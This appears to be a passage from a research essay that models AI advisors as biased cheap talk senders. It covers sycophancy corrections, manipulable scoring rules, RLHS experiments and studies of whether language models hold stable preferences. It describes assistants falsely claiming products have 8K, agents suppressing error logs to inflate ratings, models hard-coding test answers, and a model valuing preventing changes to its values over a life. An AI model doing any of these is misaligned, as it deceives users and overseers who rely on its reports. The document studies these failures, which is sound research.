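One reply to all this is that the bias belongs to the raters. The advisor merely inherits it, and a developer who can measure it can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that would do the job. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false views no more often than the base policy did. Standard training produces this policy if the developer first subtracts from the reward of every endorsing response a penalty of

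$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the running example, the penalty of 0.5 makes the two rewards equal and keeps endorsement at 30 per cent at every value of $\beta$.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used a simpler method. They placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the reward model scored, and sampling with this modified reward model gave less sycophantic responses than sampling with the original. Developers can also reward accuracy or good outcomes instead of approval, though this raises separate problems. So the reply is right that developers can alter the bias an advisor gets from its raters.

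The correction is less successful as a defence of a constant bias. The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user's view is false, so the developer must know which views are false, and on hard questions the raters failed to recognise them. Penalising agreement everywhere would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an imperfect one may learn to endorse views in ways the detector misses, for instance by selective framing. Finally, the correction only prevents an increase, so the policy still endorses the 30 per cent of false views that the base policy endorsed.

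The right penalty also differs for each prompt and each value of $\beta$. Because calculating it prompt by prompt takes too much computation at scale, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps agreement with false views at its old level on average. But they found a tilt towards agreement on only 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. A uniform penalty large enough to offset those cases on average would under-correct some of them, and would push the advisor further towards contradiction on prompts where the reward already favoured correcting the user. The average bias would be smaller, but the bias would still vary from prompt to prompt.

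## Whether rewarding accuracy or good outcomes removes the bias

If rewarding approval biases an advisor towards its users' opinions, the obvious remedy is to reward its advice based on what happened afterwards. Developers can do this with forecasts, and with any recommendation whose result shows up later. A good argument that this should work is that, for one family of rewards, honest reports provably earn the highest expected reward.

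A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the highest payment when it reports what it believes. The usual example is the quadratic or Brier score, which charges the forecaster the squared distance between the report $r$ and the outcome $y$. If the forecaster expects $y$ to average $m$, its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-y)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(y)+(r-m)^2.$$

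The report does not affect the variance, so the best report is $m$. Someone who thinks rain has a 70 per cent chance expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.22 by reporting 0.8. If a cheap talk sender has this payoff and the user acts on the report, the sender wants the same action as the user. The bias is therefore zero in every state and with every user, and full revelation is an equilibrium. The user's opinion does not appear in the formula, so the reward no longer favours agreement with the user.

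The argument needs three conditions: someone must observe the outcome, the report must not affect it, and the trained model must maximise its expected score. The first two depend on how people use the advice, and they are doubtful because people mostly ask for advice to act on it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) introduces performative forecasts, which influence the event they are about, with the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers withdraw their money when the figure is high. Suppose that a report of $r$ makes the probability of a run $0.1+0.8r$. Only a forecast of 0.5 then matches the probability it brings about, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A report of 0 reduces the probability of a run to 0.1,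 and a report of 1 raises it to 0.9, so each has an expected squared error of only 0.1. The expected squared error at any report is $0.25-0.6(r-0.5)^2$, which is highest at 0.5, so the only honest forecast has the worst expected score.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this to the variance term in the loss. For an event with probability $p$ the variance is $p(1-p)$, which a forecaster ordinarily can't change. Here a report of 0 adds 0.01 in error but cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.09. The forecaster gains by making the bank's future more predictable, whether the bank survives or fails.

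Small changes in circumstances can reverse the direction in which scoring pushes the forecast. If the probability of a run is $0.08+0.8r$, a score-maximising forecaster reports 0, which has the lowest expected loss and calms the depositors. Raising the background risk by four percentage points, to $0.12+0.8r$, makes 1 the report with the lowest expected loss, and that report panics them.

Most forecasts have less influence than this, but weak influence also distorts the report. If the probability is $0.64+0.2r$, the honest forecast is 0.8, but the best-scoring report is 0.9, and the event then happens with probability 0.82. If the probability is $0.16+0.2r$, the honest forecast is 0.2 and the best-scoring report is 0.1. The forecaster exaggerates upwards when the event is likely and downwards when it is unlikely, so no single value of $b$ describes both cases.

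Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast scores best when forecasts have no influence), some relationship between forecast and outcome makes a dishonest forecast optimal. If one draws that relationship at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it brings about, leaving aside forecasts that put a probability at exactly 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random relationships with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases.

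Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error as small as one likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules penalize errors very unevenly, so a mistake near two thirds might be penalized exponentially more than the same mistake near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and some error roughly proportional to the influence remains. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found that proper scores can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where the user can audit the expert.

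A better remedy is to change the training so that the developer collects outcomes under the current forecast, trains the next forecast to match them, and repeats. No step rewards the model for moving the outcome, because the outcomes are already in the data. Starting from 0.9 in the first bank example, the forecasts go to 0.82, then 0.756, and reach 0.543 after ten rounds, close to the honest 0.5. However, there may be more than one honest forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Repeated retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts at 0.55, and at 0.9 if it starts at 0.65. Both final forecasts are accurate, so how likely the bank is to fail depends on the starting forecast.

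This also limits how far the problem applies to language models. A model that learns to forecast from resolved historical questions is never rewarded for influencing anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways that models could come to influence outcomes anyway. The model might compare possible reports by their expected score, or learn from historical data to seek high scores and continue to do so in a setting where it has influence. Developers or markets might also keep whichever models score best in use, which selects for influence even if no training step does. I would put more weight on this last possibility than on the others, because it needs no planning by the model.

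Conditioning the forecast on people's response removes this kind of influence. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents the infections, so no unconditional forecast can be right. A pair of conditional forecasts could correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. The forecast affects infections only through the government's response, so it doesn't change the probability of infections given that response. But someone then uses the pair to choose whether to impose distancing, and only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against an outcome.

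### Advice on a choice

Suppose a user has to choose between option A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and option B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The advisor knows both probabilities and reports one for each option. The user picks the option with the higher report, and the advisor is scored by quadratic loss on that option. If the advisor reports honestly, the user picks A and the advisor's expected loss is 0.24. If the advisor reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the user picks B and the advisor's expected loss falls to 0.09. The user's chance of success drops from 0.6 to 0.1. Nobody can expose the lie, because nobody sees whether A would have succeeded, and the advisor's forecast for B was correct.

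Whether an advisor rewarded for accuracy gains by lying depends on how likely each option is to succeed. The expected loss on an honest forecast, $p(1-p)$, is largest when $p$ is one half. If every option is more likely to succeed than to fail, the best option is also the most predictable, and the advisor has no reason to lie. If every option is more likely to fail, the worst option is the most predictable, so the same advisor under the same reward has a reason to lie to get that option chosen.

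A decision rule is how the user turns forecasts into a choice. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010, as Hudson recounts, that if the user always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice. The resulting incentive to misreport need not favour predictable options. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) consider a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company uses a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The market's current forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two fifths for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast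 hasn't changed. If the expert lowers the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

Some recommendations don't have this problem. For example, anyone can look up how a share performed after an analyst recommended it, whether or not a particular client bought it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that a developer can safely score such a recommendation by the value it would have produced, as long as the advice doesn't affect the outcome used for scoring. The guarantee fails when the user always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action. Medical treatment, hiring and most personal decisions look more like this case.

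### What makes an honest recommendation pay

One solution is for the user to sometimes choose at random. Chen and colleagues show that the advisor has a strict incentive to forecast every option honestly only if the user takes each option with some positive probability and divides the score by that probability. Suppose the user takes the option with the better forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Dividing by these probabilities cancels the effect of the choice, so the advisor's expected loss is $0.24+0.09=0.33$ whichever option it favours. Reporting 0.05 for A now adds $0.55^2 \approx 0.30$ to the loss.

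This lowers the user's success rate from 60 to 55 per cent. A smaller chance of taking the worse option would lower it less, but would also make the advisor's reward depend on rare events with enormous weights. Hudson objects that people can't credibly commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and that very small probabilities would require very large amounts of training data.

The alternative is to give the advisor a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will follow from it. They prove that the rewards which make honest recommendation optimal are those that give or sell the expert shares in the user's utility. In a simple version the expert reports an expected utility $\hat\mu$, the user follows the recommendation and obtains $y$, and the expert receives

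$$\hat\mu\,y-\tfrac12\hat\mu^2.$$

This amounts to buying $\hat\mu$ shares at a price that rises with each share. The expert stops buying when the price reaches what a share is worth, so the number of shares bought reveals the expected utility. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the best report for an option with success probability $p$ is $p$, and the expected payment is $p^2/2$. The expert therefore expects 0.18 from recommending A and 0.005 from recommending B.

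For outcomes worth 0 or 1, the formula equals half of $y-(y-\hat\mu)^2$, where $y$ is the user's success and $(y-\hat\mu)^2$ is the quadratic loss. The expert had a reason to recommend B when rewarded for accuracy alone, and adding the user's success to the reward removes that reason. So the reward can include accuracy, but it must also include the user's welfare.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with more than two outcomes, a reward that guarantees honest recommendations can't also give strict incentives to report anything about the recommended action's outcomes beyond their expected utility. An expert who received extra reward for predicting the exact size of a loss, for example, would tend to recommend actions whose losses are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit when the user knows that any two options differ in expected utility by more than some amount $\Delta$.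 The developer can then add an accuracy score of at most $\Delta$, which is too small to give a worse recommendation a higher expected reward.

Both schemes require someone to write down the user's utility, which scoring accuracy was supposed to make unnecessary. In effect, the result is that an advisor has no bias if its reward already contains the user's objective. That is true, but the developer still has to specify that objective, and the difficulty of doing so is what led to training on human judgements.

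Hudson's own proposal uses two advisors, so the utility does not have to be written down. Each advisor receives its accuracy score minus the other's. If the user picks an option that is easy to predict, both advisors predict it well and neither gains. Suppose both advisors understate A's prospects and the user is about to pick B. Either advisor can then give the honest forecast of 0.6 for A. If the user judges each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts, the user picks A, and the honest advisor gains about 0.30 while the other loses the same amount. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best option and receives an accurate forecast for it. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

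The proof assumes that both advisors know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with a reward that included the forecast's effect on the user's choice. Without competition, accuracy across all the options rose early and then fell, and the user's utility levelled off. With the zero-sum reward, both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

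An advisor can also mislead by its choice of what to forecast, even if every probability is right. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a manager deciding whether to replace a software system. The possible results are worth 10 (exceeds the target), 9 (meets it), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). The old system's probabilities are 0.05, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05, and the new one's are 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. If the manager sees all four probabilities, the expected value is 7.6 for the old system and 7.45 for the new one. If the advisor reports only the combined probability of failure and the manager assumes both kinds are equally likely, the values become 7.1 and 7.825, and the manager installs the new system.

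Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward can strictly induce a single advisor to give the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision. The crudest summary is sometimes sufficient, so it must earn the top reward in those cases. The advisor can then give it in other cases without the user noticing. Adding a second advisor solves this. The second advisor may split the first one's categories, and it gains reward at the first one's expense if the split changes the decision. The paper applies the idea to language models that pick a small set of software tests, which a weaker model must use to judge which of two programs is better.

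### Experts who want to look accurate

Most human advisors have no formal score, but they care about how good their clients think they are. Economists have studied cheap talk in which this is the sender's only motive. Such a sender has no preferred action. Pavesi and Scotti (2014), in *Experts, Conflicts of Interest, and Reputation for Ability*, report Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that it still cannot be honest under very general conditions, because it leans towards what people already believe.

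An expert who wants to seem competent may withhold a useful warning, as this example with invented numbers shows. A good expert's yes-or-no signal is right 90 per cent of the time and a mediocre expert's 60 per cent. The expert is equally likely to be either kind, and nobody, including the expert, knows which. The expert's reputation is the probability the audience gives to the expert being good. If the audience assumes that the expert reports the signal honestly, a correct report raises this probability to 0.6 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2. Suppose a machine has a 20 per cent chance of a fault, and the expert's signal indicates one, which raises the chance to 43 per cent. The expert's expected reputation is 0.37 after reporting a fault and 0.43 after reporting no fault, so the expert reports no fault. An audience that understands this learns nothing from the report, although a 43 per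 cent risk might have justified an inspection.

With these numbers, honest reporting is possible only if the initial probability of a fault is between 25 and 75 per cent. Outside that range, reports lean towards whatever the audience already believes. This bias resembles sycophancy but arises from a wish to be right. A developer who marks a model's answers only as right or wrong creates the same incentive to give the likelier answer. A quadratic score on a stated probability avoids this incentive, because the best report is then 0.43.

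Pavesi and Scotti study an expert who also has a known interest in one answer, such as a financial analyst who gains from optimism. Concern for reputation can restrain such an expert, but beyond a certain level, more reputation makes honesty harder to sustain. The client gives more weight to a highly reputable analyst's report, which makes misreporting more profitable, and the analyst has less reputation left to gain. When the conflict of interest is severe, a client may do better with a less reputable advisor.

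The problem gets worse if the advice determines whether anyone can check it. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) begins with an investor who takes advice not to fund a start-up and so never learns whether it would have succeeded. Suppose the same expert as before assesses a start-up with a 40 per cent chance of success, and a favourable signal raises that chance to 67 per cent. The expert reports honestly if everyone will see the result either way. But if nobody learns what a rejected start-up would have done, recommending investment gives an expected reputation of 0.47 and recommending rejection gives 0.53, so the expert advises against an investment that would probably have succeeded. Rejection gives the better reputation because the audience already doubts the start-up and credits the expert with a signal that matches those doubts.

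In Camara's model, a higher reputation can again make the expert less credible, because a trusted expert's rejection is more likely to stop everyone from trying the product and learning whether it is good. Reviews by other customers and competing experts reduce the distortion, because they supply information that the expert doesn't control. For an AI advisor with a public track record, advising against something would be the safest answer whenever such advice leaves no trace in the record.

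### Rewarding what happened to the user

A developer can also skip the forecast and reward the advisor for how things turned out for the user. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see a table with the price and eight features of three products. The researchers measured the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid 1,250 dollars when a suitable product was available for 1,000 scored 0.8.

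When raters judged the assistant at the end of the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better on average to leave the shop. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant said that two of the three had it when none did. Liang and colleagues then changed only when raters gave feedback. Raters now gave it after a simulation showed them what the customer bought and whether it met the requirement. With this change, satisfaction and utility rose together, and utility ended above zero. The assistant trained this way told the customer that no television in the shop had 8K.

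They argue that a rater at the end of a conversation has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's words influence that prediction. A rater with hindsight sees a simulated outcome, so doesn't need to predict it. They argue that this holds even if the simulator is wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant has no incentive to try to influence them. This seems right about deception, but a mistaken simulator would still produce a bias. If it overrated expensive televisions, training would favour assistants that recommend them.

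The main experiments used small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger language model played both customer and rater. An online study with human participants also found higher utility and satisfaction with hindsight training. The setting favors the method, however, because buyers soon find out whether a television has 8K. They might never find out that a cheaper one would have been good enough, which is the same problem as the unseen option A.

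In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when raters see only part of what the AI did. They assume that a rater chooses between two courses of events by how good each appears, with the same kind of randomness as in the reward model described earlier. They prove that, under certain conditions, training is guaranteed to produce at least one of two failures. These are deceptive inflation, where the AI makes its performance look better than it is, and overjustification, where it gives up some real performance to make a good impression.

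Simple examples show how each can raise an agent's reward. Suppose an agent completes a task 70 per cent of the time, and the rater sees only a log. If failures appear in the log, the agent's average reward is 0.7. If the agent suppresses the error messages and the rater takes a clean log for success, the reward rises to 1 and the user is worse informed. Suppose another agent always succeeds, but the rater can't tell and gives it 0.7. A long demonstration would convince the rater, who would then give it 0.9, which is 1 for success minus 0.1 for the user's wasted time. Training therefore reinforces the demonstration, although the user would be better off without it.

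Lang and colleagues find that developers can sometimes correct for this by modelling what the rater could see, and the feedback then determines the true objective up to a constant. In other realistic cases, different objectives would produce exactly the same feedback. The developer then can't calculate the advisor's bias, however much feedback they collect, because several values fit the data equally well.

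When the outcome is measured also matters. Suppose a developer rewards a course adviser for students' marks at the end of the first term, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the workload that maximises those marks is always 0.1 lighter than the one that serves the student best in the long run. The adviser's reward then has a bias of −0.1, fixed before any conversation begins, because the measurement is wrong by the same amount for every student. This is very close to the sender that Crawford and Sobel described, and if the adviser best-responded to a student who knew the bias, it could credibly recommend only a "light" or a "heavy" load. If early marks are a good guide for some students and a poor one for others, the bias varies with the student.

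## Whether language models have stable preferences over outcomes

An AI course adviser trained on first-term marks fits the cheap talk model only if it has a stable ranking of the actions a student could take and chooses its messages to get the student to take the one it ranks highest. If it has such a ranking but doesn't use it to choose messages, its bias doesn't explain its advice.

The sender must rank even similar outcomes consistently. In the four-interval equilibrium at $b=0.04$, the sender must prefer the action 0.095 to the action 0.345 when the state is just below 0.18, and the reverse when it is just above. An advisor that always ranks good outcomes above disasters, but orders similar outcomes differently from one conversation to the next, would not produce those intervals. The receiver answers each message with one definite action, so the order of the sender's preferences is enough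 to fix the equilibria. The strength of those preferences would matter if the sender were unsure how the receiver would react.

### A goal or a summary of behaviour

The parameter $b$ can be read as a goal, meaning that something in the model represents the outcome it favours and the model picks messages to bring that outcome about. It can also be read as a summary of behaviour, meaning that the advice matches what a sender with that bias would choose, whatever process produced it. Economists usually settle for this as-if reading because they can observe choices but not motives. It also assumes less about the model, since a system can learn by trial and error which messages earn high reward, without deliberate planning.

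The goal reading is more useful when circumstances change. Suppose an advisor reports $s+0.1$ to users who take its reports at face value. It could be a best-responding sender with a bias of 0.1 or a model with a trained habit of adding 0.1. If users learn to subtract 0.1, the best-responding sender moves to $s+0.2$, while the model with the habit still reports $s+0.1$ and users recover the truth. Because a best-responding sender adds its bias to the correction it expects, reports made under a single correction can't separate the bias from the expected correction. An offset of 0.1 could come from $b=0.1$ and users whom the sender expects to believe its reports, or from $b=0.05$ and users whom it expects to subtract 0.05. An as-if bias is therefore a safe guide only while users keep interpreting the advice in the same way.

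*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against inferring a model's goal from its reward. The essay calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner expects that most trained policies won't be reward optimisers. The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, which adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. These methods use the score only to calculate the adjustment. A model trained on user ratings may therefore flatter people because training reinforced flattery, without preferring high ratings to other outcomes. If so, Garrido-Merchán's $b$, defined as the gap between two reward functions, describes the pressure on the sender during training and need not describe what the sender pursues afterwards.

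The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputes the scope of Turner's argument, objecting that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that use a learned estimate of reward to plan while running. For language models trained with policy gradients, part of the disagreement comes from confusing what training does with what the trained model does. Training searches for a policy that scores well, but the resulting policy may or may not search for anything itself. Models sometimes cheat on tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers, but this doesn't settle whether they seek reward, because cheating can also be a reinforced habit. Turner's argument allows that trained models may have goals, perhaps including ones closely related to reward, but it means that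 researchers have to look for those goals in the models' behaviour.

### Evidence for a coherent ranking

The best-known evidence for such goals comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who in 2025 asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes described in words. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, give an account of the method. Each outcome $i$ gets an average utility $\mu_i$ and a noise level $\sigma_i$, and the probability that the model chooses $i$ over $j$ is

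$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the gap in utility equals the combined noise, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities also give exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one country that the model treats as equal to one life in another.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities fitted each model's choices well, and that the fit improved with scale. The choices stayed consistent when the questions were translated into seven languages or reworded, and when the options were relabelled. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

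In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were government policies or saving people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome. A model that chose at random, or whose ranking changed from question to question, could not produce this result, so these models do have a ranking when asked to choose between outcomes in a fixed format.

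### Stretching the ranking to new cases

A utility function that fits a list of choices may still fail on outcomes outside the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by changing the outcomes. They took 100 statements from the set used by Mazeika and colleagues and had a language model write seven versions of each, with progressively more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative, so the proportion of comparisons won should never fall from one version to the next.

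On average across 16 model configurations, the proportion of wins never fell in 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models could identify the better of two versions of the same statement, choosing it 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared the two directly, but failures appeared when they compared those versions with something else.

| Model | No reasoning | With reasoning |
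|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The table gives the percentage of sequences without a reversal. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering raised this percentage in five of the six cases, and by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family. Size mattered less. The full GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller Mini, with or without reasoning.

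The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole sequence. If each of the six steps went the right way 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 60 per cent of sequences would pass. The overall trend was usually upwards, and a version's position on its ladder helped to predict held-out choices for 95 per cent of ladders. The test is lenient in one respect, because a model that always chose the same side, however good the outcome became, would never show a reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also notably flat curves, so some of its consistency may be insensitivity. The evidence fits a model that has a rough ranking of outcomes and applies it unevenly. Such a ranking is enough to predict the model's choices broadly, but probably not to predict where a cutoff at 0.18 would fall.

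Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning, 89 per cent of sequences about life and species passed, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom.

### Estimating what the user wants

Because bias is measured from the user's ideal action, it also depends on what the advisor thinks the user wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for judgements in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels. In separate questions, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another. The two kinds of answer should agree. If the person would pay at most 400 dollars for one flight and 460 for a second, and both have the same price, the price of the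 second would have to rise by 60 dollars before the person was indifferent between them.

For every model, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that a single utility function explained all the average answers. Depending on the model, results from the two types of question differed significantly in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons and favoured different offers in 2 to 13 per cent. The best-fitting single utility function left an error of 2 to 6 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

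These are estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how someone asks, and the study has no human comparison. But even an assistant that wanted exactly what the user wants would recommend different hotels for different wordings of the question if it relied on these estimates. The gap between its recommendations and the user's ideal would therefore vary with the wording.

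### The same question in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether their results held up under rewording and unrelated text, but not under a change of task. Trhlik and colleagues varied the task by having models answer each question either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments. The first ranked countries on qualities such as beauty or democracy, and the second elicited utilities for 50 outcomes.

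The overall order of the 50 outcomes was nearly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 would mean the same order. However, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in the most extreme context was 2.47 times the rate in the least extreme one. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

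A simple objective shows what a shift of this size could do to a cheap talk sender. Suppose an advisor cares about the accuracy of the user's decision and also gains from a higher action, so that its payoff is

$$-(a-s)^2+2ka.$$

The model's objective is highest at the action $s+k$, so its bias is $k$, the rate at which the objective trades one concern against the other. If $k$ is 0.04 in one context and 2.47 times as large in another, the most informative equilibrium drops from four intervals to two, and the user's expected loss rises from 0.013 to 0.031. This assumes the user knows which value applies.

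The figure of 2.47 compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, so it overstates the difference a user would normally see. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55, which would leave three intervals in the example. Some of the spread must also be sampling noise, but noise can't explain all of the context effect. In the country experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task shifted the choices significantly in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the randomness of the sampling. All five models also shifted in the same direction, towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when they had no task.

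Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants to read. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would choose, in which case it could have one fixed set of values that it rarely expresses. Either explanation makes the slant depend on the task, so the difference matters little to the person reading the advice.

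### Preferences that do not motivate

A stable ranking is useful to the cheap talk model only if it affects what the sender does. After fitting the utilities, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In each of 8,400 pairs of entries, one entry was written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged the pairs without seeing the promises.

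The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, and larger gaps in utility didn't produce one. Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason first only on the essay task, where it made no difference.

The models could do better work when the prompt called for it. Telling them that the competition was important and that they had to perform well produced the winning entry 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries written after the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent of the time. Entries whose success would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause. So consequences can affect the writing, at least where developers have probably trained models to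 avoid contributing to harm.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation. This seems right for effort, but a cheap talk sender only needs to choose between messages, which is closer to the choices that the models made consistently. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences may therefore influence recommendations without motivating the model more broadly. That would be enough to slant advice, but it would not show that the model anticipates how a user will discount the slant and adjusts to it, which is the part of the theory that produces intervals.

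### Systematic and random error

Another approach measures how much of a model's error is repeatable, rather than measuring its preferences. If a model answers the same question many times, its average squared error is the square of its average error plus the variance of its answers. Research published by Anthropic in 2026 defines error incoherence as the share of this squared error due to variance. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are random, a condition the researchers call a "hot mess".

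Suppose a report in the advice game is too high by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The squared bias is 0.0016 and the variance is 0.0144, so 90 per cent of the mean squared error is random. A user who gets one answer would hardly notice the bias. Averaging nine independent answers cuts the variance to 0.0016 but leaves the bias unchanged, so half of the remaining mean squared error is systematic.

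The research, done in summer 2025 on reasoning models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, found that errors became more random as tasks grew longer. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, called this relationship extremely robust in a reply to critics. Scale had mixed effects, and more intelligent models did not consistently make less random errors on a fixed task. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the result may differ on current ones.

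The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this technical measure is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model that always makes the same arithmetic mistake has an error incoherence of 0 but isn't pursuing anything. A critic quoted by Sohl-Dickstein similarly distinguishes bias from lack of ability from bias from lack of propensity. An error incoherence of 0 doesn't imply a constant bias either. If an advisor is always 0.1 too high on half of its questions and always 0.1 too low on the rest, its errors are repeatable, but no single $b$ describes them. The sycophantic advisor could be like this, since its slant reverses with the user's opinion.

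### What training fixes and what it leaves open

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracks language models' preferences through training to see when they form, using a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical scenario, somebody has baked a bad cake and asks an expert for an opinion. The psychological model describes the expert's reply as a balance of three concerns: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The speaker chooses words by predicting how the listener will interpret them, much like the sender in a cheap talk game. The researchers inferred how much weight each language model gives the three concerns from the replies it chose.

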